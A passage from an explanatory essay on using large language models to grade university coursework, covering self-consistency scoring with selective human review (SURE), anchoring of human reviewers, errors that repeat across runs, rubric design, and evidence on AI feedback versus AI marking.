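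When graders could see GPT-5.1's marks, the median difference between marks shrank but the average difference did not, which Vanhoyweghen and colleagues interpret as a sign of anchoring. Several graders also felt more consistent and confident. They might feel the same if GPT-5.1 had led them all to the same wrong mark, so their closer agreement doesn't show that the marks became more accurate.

The researchers had hoped to use disagreement among the five runs to decide which marks to check, but no threshold reliably separated errors from harmless variation, so they kept a person checking every answer.

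### Checking only the doubtful marks

In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals and colleagues (2026) had more success with disagreement between runs. In their method, SURE, a model scores each answer 20 times. The most frequent score becomes the proposed mark, and its share of the runs is the certainty. If 13 runs give an answer 0.75 points, five give 0.5 and two give 1, the proposed mark is 0.75 and the certainty is 65%. A person reviews answers with a certainty below 70%.

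The test used 46 graduate students' answers to 130 questions from five assignments in a programming course for psychology students. Up to four people had marked each answer, and the researchers treated the most common score as correct. They used the first assignment to choose the 70% threshold and the other four to test it. They tested three small models and a combination that pooled those models' scores.

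| Marker, on the four test assignments | Estimated chance of a correct score | Average error, in marks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human graders | 91–95% | −3.9 to +1.6 |
| Three models combined, with SURE | 93% | −0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, with SURE | 89% | −2.7 |
| gpt-5-nano, with SURE | 87% | −3.7 |
| gpt-4.1-nano, with SURE | 78% | −4.5 |

The combination did about as well as an average human grader. On each test assignment, 84–91% of its grades fell between the lowest and highest that the human markers would have given, and none was more than 0.4 points outside that range on a ten-point scale. Without review, the same combination marked one student 3.2 points too low.

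Human review did not remove all the under-marking. On the first assignment, every set-up still marked too low, by an average of 0.9 to 1.6 points out of 100. On the other four, the remaining error for the combination of models was too small to distinguish from zero, but each single model still marked too low. The strictest human grader was about as harsh as gpt-5-nano.

Greater accuracy also meant saving less time. On the first assignment, where the researchers had tuned the threshold, SURE saved up to 90% of human grading time. On the others, the combination saved 26–58%. Single models often saved more, partly because people never reviewed many of their errors.

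These results probably overstate how well SURE works. The researchers simulated human review by replacing the machine's scores on flagged answers with scores that human graders had given earlier, without seeing a machine mark, so anchoring could not occur. The same graders' scores also defined which marks were correct, so the replacements were likely to count as improvements. A university that wants similar results should at least hide the machine's score from the person who marks a flagged answer.

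In a further test, the researchers ran the larger gpt-5 seven times on each answer. Its scores rarely varied, so SURE saved about 93% of human grading time. Course grades for 40 of the 46 students fell within the human range, compared with 36 when nobody reviewed gpt-5's majority scores. Combining gpt-5 with two weaker models and reviewing the flagged answers raised the number to 44 but reduced the time saved to about 40%.

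### Errors that every run repeats

Suppose a student writes a correct but unusual program, and a model gives it half marks in all 20 runs because it differs from the usual solution. Because the runs all agree, the certainty is 100% and nobody checks the mark. Disagreement between runs can reveal only errors that vary from run to run. Korthals and colleagues found that incorrect scores often had unanimous or nearly unanimous support.

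SURE would probably miss more errors on essays, because the models that marked the psychology assignments gave almost the same marks each time, whether or not those marks were right. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* tested AI grading on handwritten exams. The AI's marks differed from the instructor's by an average of 0.68 marks, and the bias remained when it graded the exams again a week later.

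When a model keeps making the same error, combining it with other models exposes the error only if they make different ones. The models often made different errors on the programming answers, but mostly made the same ones on the psychology assignments.

The Claude Code study recommends human judgement for students near grade boundaries. This is sensible when errors are small, but it would miss a First-class essay worth 75 that a model marks at 63, because 63 is not near the boundary of 70.

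Another method compares a mark with the student's other marks. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty, to help decide which answers a person should see. Software can use these estimates to predict how well a student should do on a question, so a zero for a strong student on an easy question looks suspicious even if the model gives the same mark every time it grades that answer. But the method would miss the error if the model marked everyone ten marks too low, because the predictions are based on those same marks.

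Lecturers can find repeated errors by marking a random sample of the unflagged answers without seeing the machine's scores. If 5% of those answers have wrong marks, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly marked answer. Sampling corrects only the answers in the sample, so lecturers still have to decide whether to recalibrate the grader or mark everything by hand.

### What review can repair, and what needs another remedy

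Human review gives the student one settled mark but doesn't make it fully reproducible, because another reviewer might have chosen a different one. A clearer rubric can prevent some of the variation. In Brussels, one points scheme gave four points out of ten for "factoring correctly", and GPT-5.1 awarded them for factorisations that did not help solve the problem. The researchers switched to smaller steps with explicit conditions. Korthals and colleagues changed a rule that required students to "explicitly" mention division by zero, and the share of wrong scores fell from 45% to 14%, although they had also changed models. Fine-tuning can also make a model less sensitive to the wording of its instructions, as it did at KAUST.

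Recalibration can correct marks that are too harsh or too generous across a whole class, but it can't correct errors in how students are ranked. Fine-tuning can improve individual marks, though the model may learn the local markers' prejudices. Reviewers will struggle to notice group bias, because on any one script a three-mark penalty for non-native phrasing looks like ordinary disagreement. The penalty becomes visible only when somebody compares many scripts or tests rewritten versions. A reviewer who shares the bias will approve the penalty. *Teacher Biases and AI*, a registered trial, will test whether access to AI reduces or increases differences in marks that depend on pupils' names, but it has no results yet.

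Human review makes a mark easier to explain if the lecturer writes the reasons from her own reading. If she only approves the model's rationale, the student gets the same text with a lecturer's name on it, which may still not describe what produced the mark. Recalibration can make the explanation worse. If the university adds four marks to every essay, a student who receives 62 gets a rationale written to justify 58. A rubric with explicit points at least lets the student check whether the points for each step add up to the total.

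Students have more reason to trust a reviewed mark if the reviewer could realistically have changed it. A university could publish how closely the machine's marks matched blind human marking, which would be more informative to students than how often reviewers changed them. Recalibration, fine-tuning and a better rubric can make a grader more trustworthy, but students won't know that unless the university tells them.

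### No AI in grading

The education writer Leon Furze, in *Racist, Robotic, and Random*, opposes using AI for grades, scores on criteria or high-stakes assessment. The post dates from the time of GPT-4, but most of its argument does not depend on that model. Furze expects AI to favour the standardised, English-language schooling that dominates its training data, and expects richer institutions to buy fairer grading than poorer ones. Furze argues that individual teachers may want only an assistant, but companies profit from AI at scale, so using it in assessment will eventually displace educators.

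Defenders of AI often reply that human markers are biased and inconsistent too. Furze answers that people can examine their prejudices and change. For instance, a teacher can recognise that a story with the looping structure of an oral tradition is not a failed linear story. Furze adds that even if AI is fairer on average, it may not be fairer to every student.

The point about averages is correct, but it applies equally to lecturers, who can be fair on average and unfair to a particular student. The ability to reflect helps students only when markers use it, and a lecturer marking a fortieth script in one evening may not. Korthals and colleagues had earlier found that human graders also overlooked rubric criteria and errors in code, and a ban on AI leaves those mistakes in place. The clearest advantage of a ban is that every student keeps a human reader who is responsible for the mark, which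 some students value for its own sake.

### AI for feedback and practice only

Furze accepts AI for practice questions, self-assessment and suggestions for improvement. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a Princeton University study, supports treating feedback and marks differently. It compared OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model, with teaching assistants on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric level for the quality of the solution 87% of the time, and the model's choices matched theirs 63–67% of the time. On the last part, the assistants' choices matched each other 93% of the time and the model's only 33%. The model often found real mistakes but penalised them more than the assistants did.

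Thirteen other assistants then ranked the feedback without knowing its source. Where both kinds of assistant had written comments, the model's comments came first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than any other option, but last in 23. Reviewers liked the detail in the model's comments on work with serious errors but found them too long for work that was mostly right. The study did not test whether students learned more from the model's comments.

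A randomised trial at the University of Michigan examined students' later work. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave teaching assistants in an economics course AI suggestions that they could adopt, edit or dismiss. The 354 students made better revisions with AI-assisted feedback than with feedback from people alone. According to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026), the gain was comparable to moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 70th. The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements against the rubric and corrected the rest. Because they saw the suggestions first, the 88% figure may overstate how often the AI was right.

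One of the assistants at KU Leuven pointed out that the alternative to AI feedback is sometimes no feedback. A flawed comment on a draft also does less harm than a wrong final mark, because the student can ignore it. However, Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automated Grading with AI?*, found that two widely used grading tools tended to rate students' work higher when it copied the tool's own suggestions than when it made equivalent changes in different words. If the same tool gives practice feedback and later marks the essay, students may gain marks for copying its suggestions.

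### AI as a second marker

A lecturer can mark the work first and then use AI to look for mistakes. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) proposes this role for GPT models after a test on handwritten exams. The AI can't anchor the original mark because the lecturer sees its output only afterwards, and it could catch a page the lecturer skipped or a sum they got wrong. This approach saves no marking time, so it should be compared with one unaided marker or with a colleague who checks a small sample.

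Deciding which disagreements matter is difficult. The models' combined marks for the psychology assignments had a typical error of about 9.3 marks. If the differences followed a bell curve, the lecturer and the models would differ by over ten marks on more than a quarter of scripts, and she would have to reread all of those. Many would be very strong or very weak essays that the models had marked too close to the middle. If she compromised each time, her own marks would move towards the middle too.

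It would be better to compare the model's mark with the mark it usually gives to work of that standard. On the psychology assignments, the models would typically give about 64 to an essay that a lecturer marked at 75, so a 64 would be no reason to reread the essay, but a 50 would be.

### AI as the first marker, with human checks

Letting AI mark first can save the most time, and the evidence for it is strongest for short answers, calculations and code with a detailed points scheme. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* found that the best models came within the human range for both agreement and reproducibility on medical short-answer questions, though none surpassed the human evaluators. Reviewed AI marks could well be more consistent than the usual marking when many teaching assistants mark a large exam in a hurry. The case is much weaker for essays,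 because the models' largest errors recur when they mark the same essay again, and reviewers have to read every essay to find them.

A reviewer who sees one proposed mark at a time can also miss steps that human graders normally take. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes how graders calibrate on sample answers, compare borderline cases and revise the rubric when unexpected answers appear. If AI marks first, the university still needs to set aside time for these steps.

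A fair test would give lecturers the same amount of time to mark essays alone as to review AI marks. For example, one group could have five hours to mark 50 essays alone, or six minutes each, and another could have the same time with AI. Both groups' marks would then be compared with those of a panel that marked the same essays slowly and independently. The Brussels researchers measured time and agreement but had no such panel. Korthals and colleagues had several careful markers but only simulated the review. Neither study can therefore show whether a hurried lecturer marks more accurately with AI than without it.
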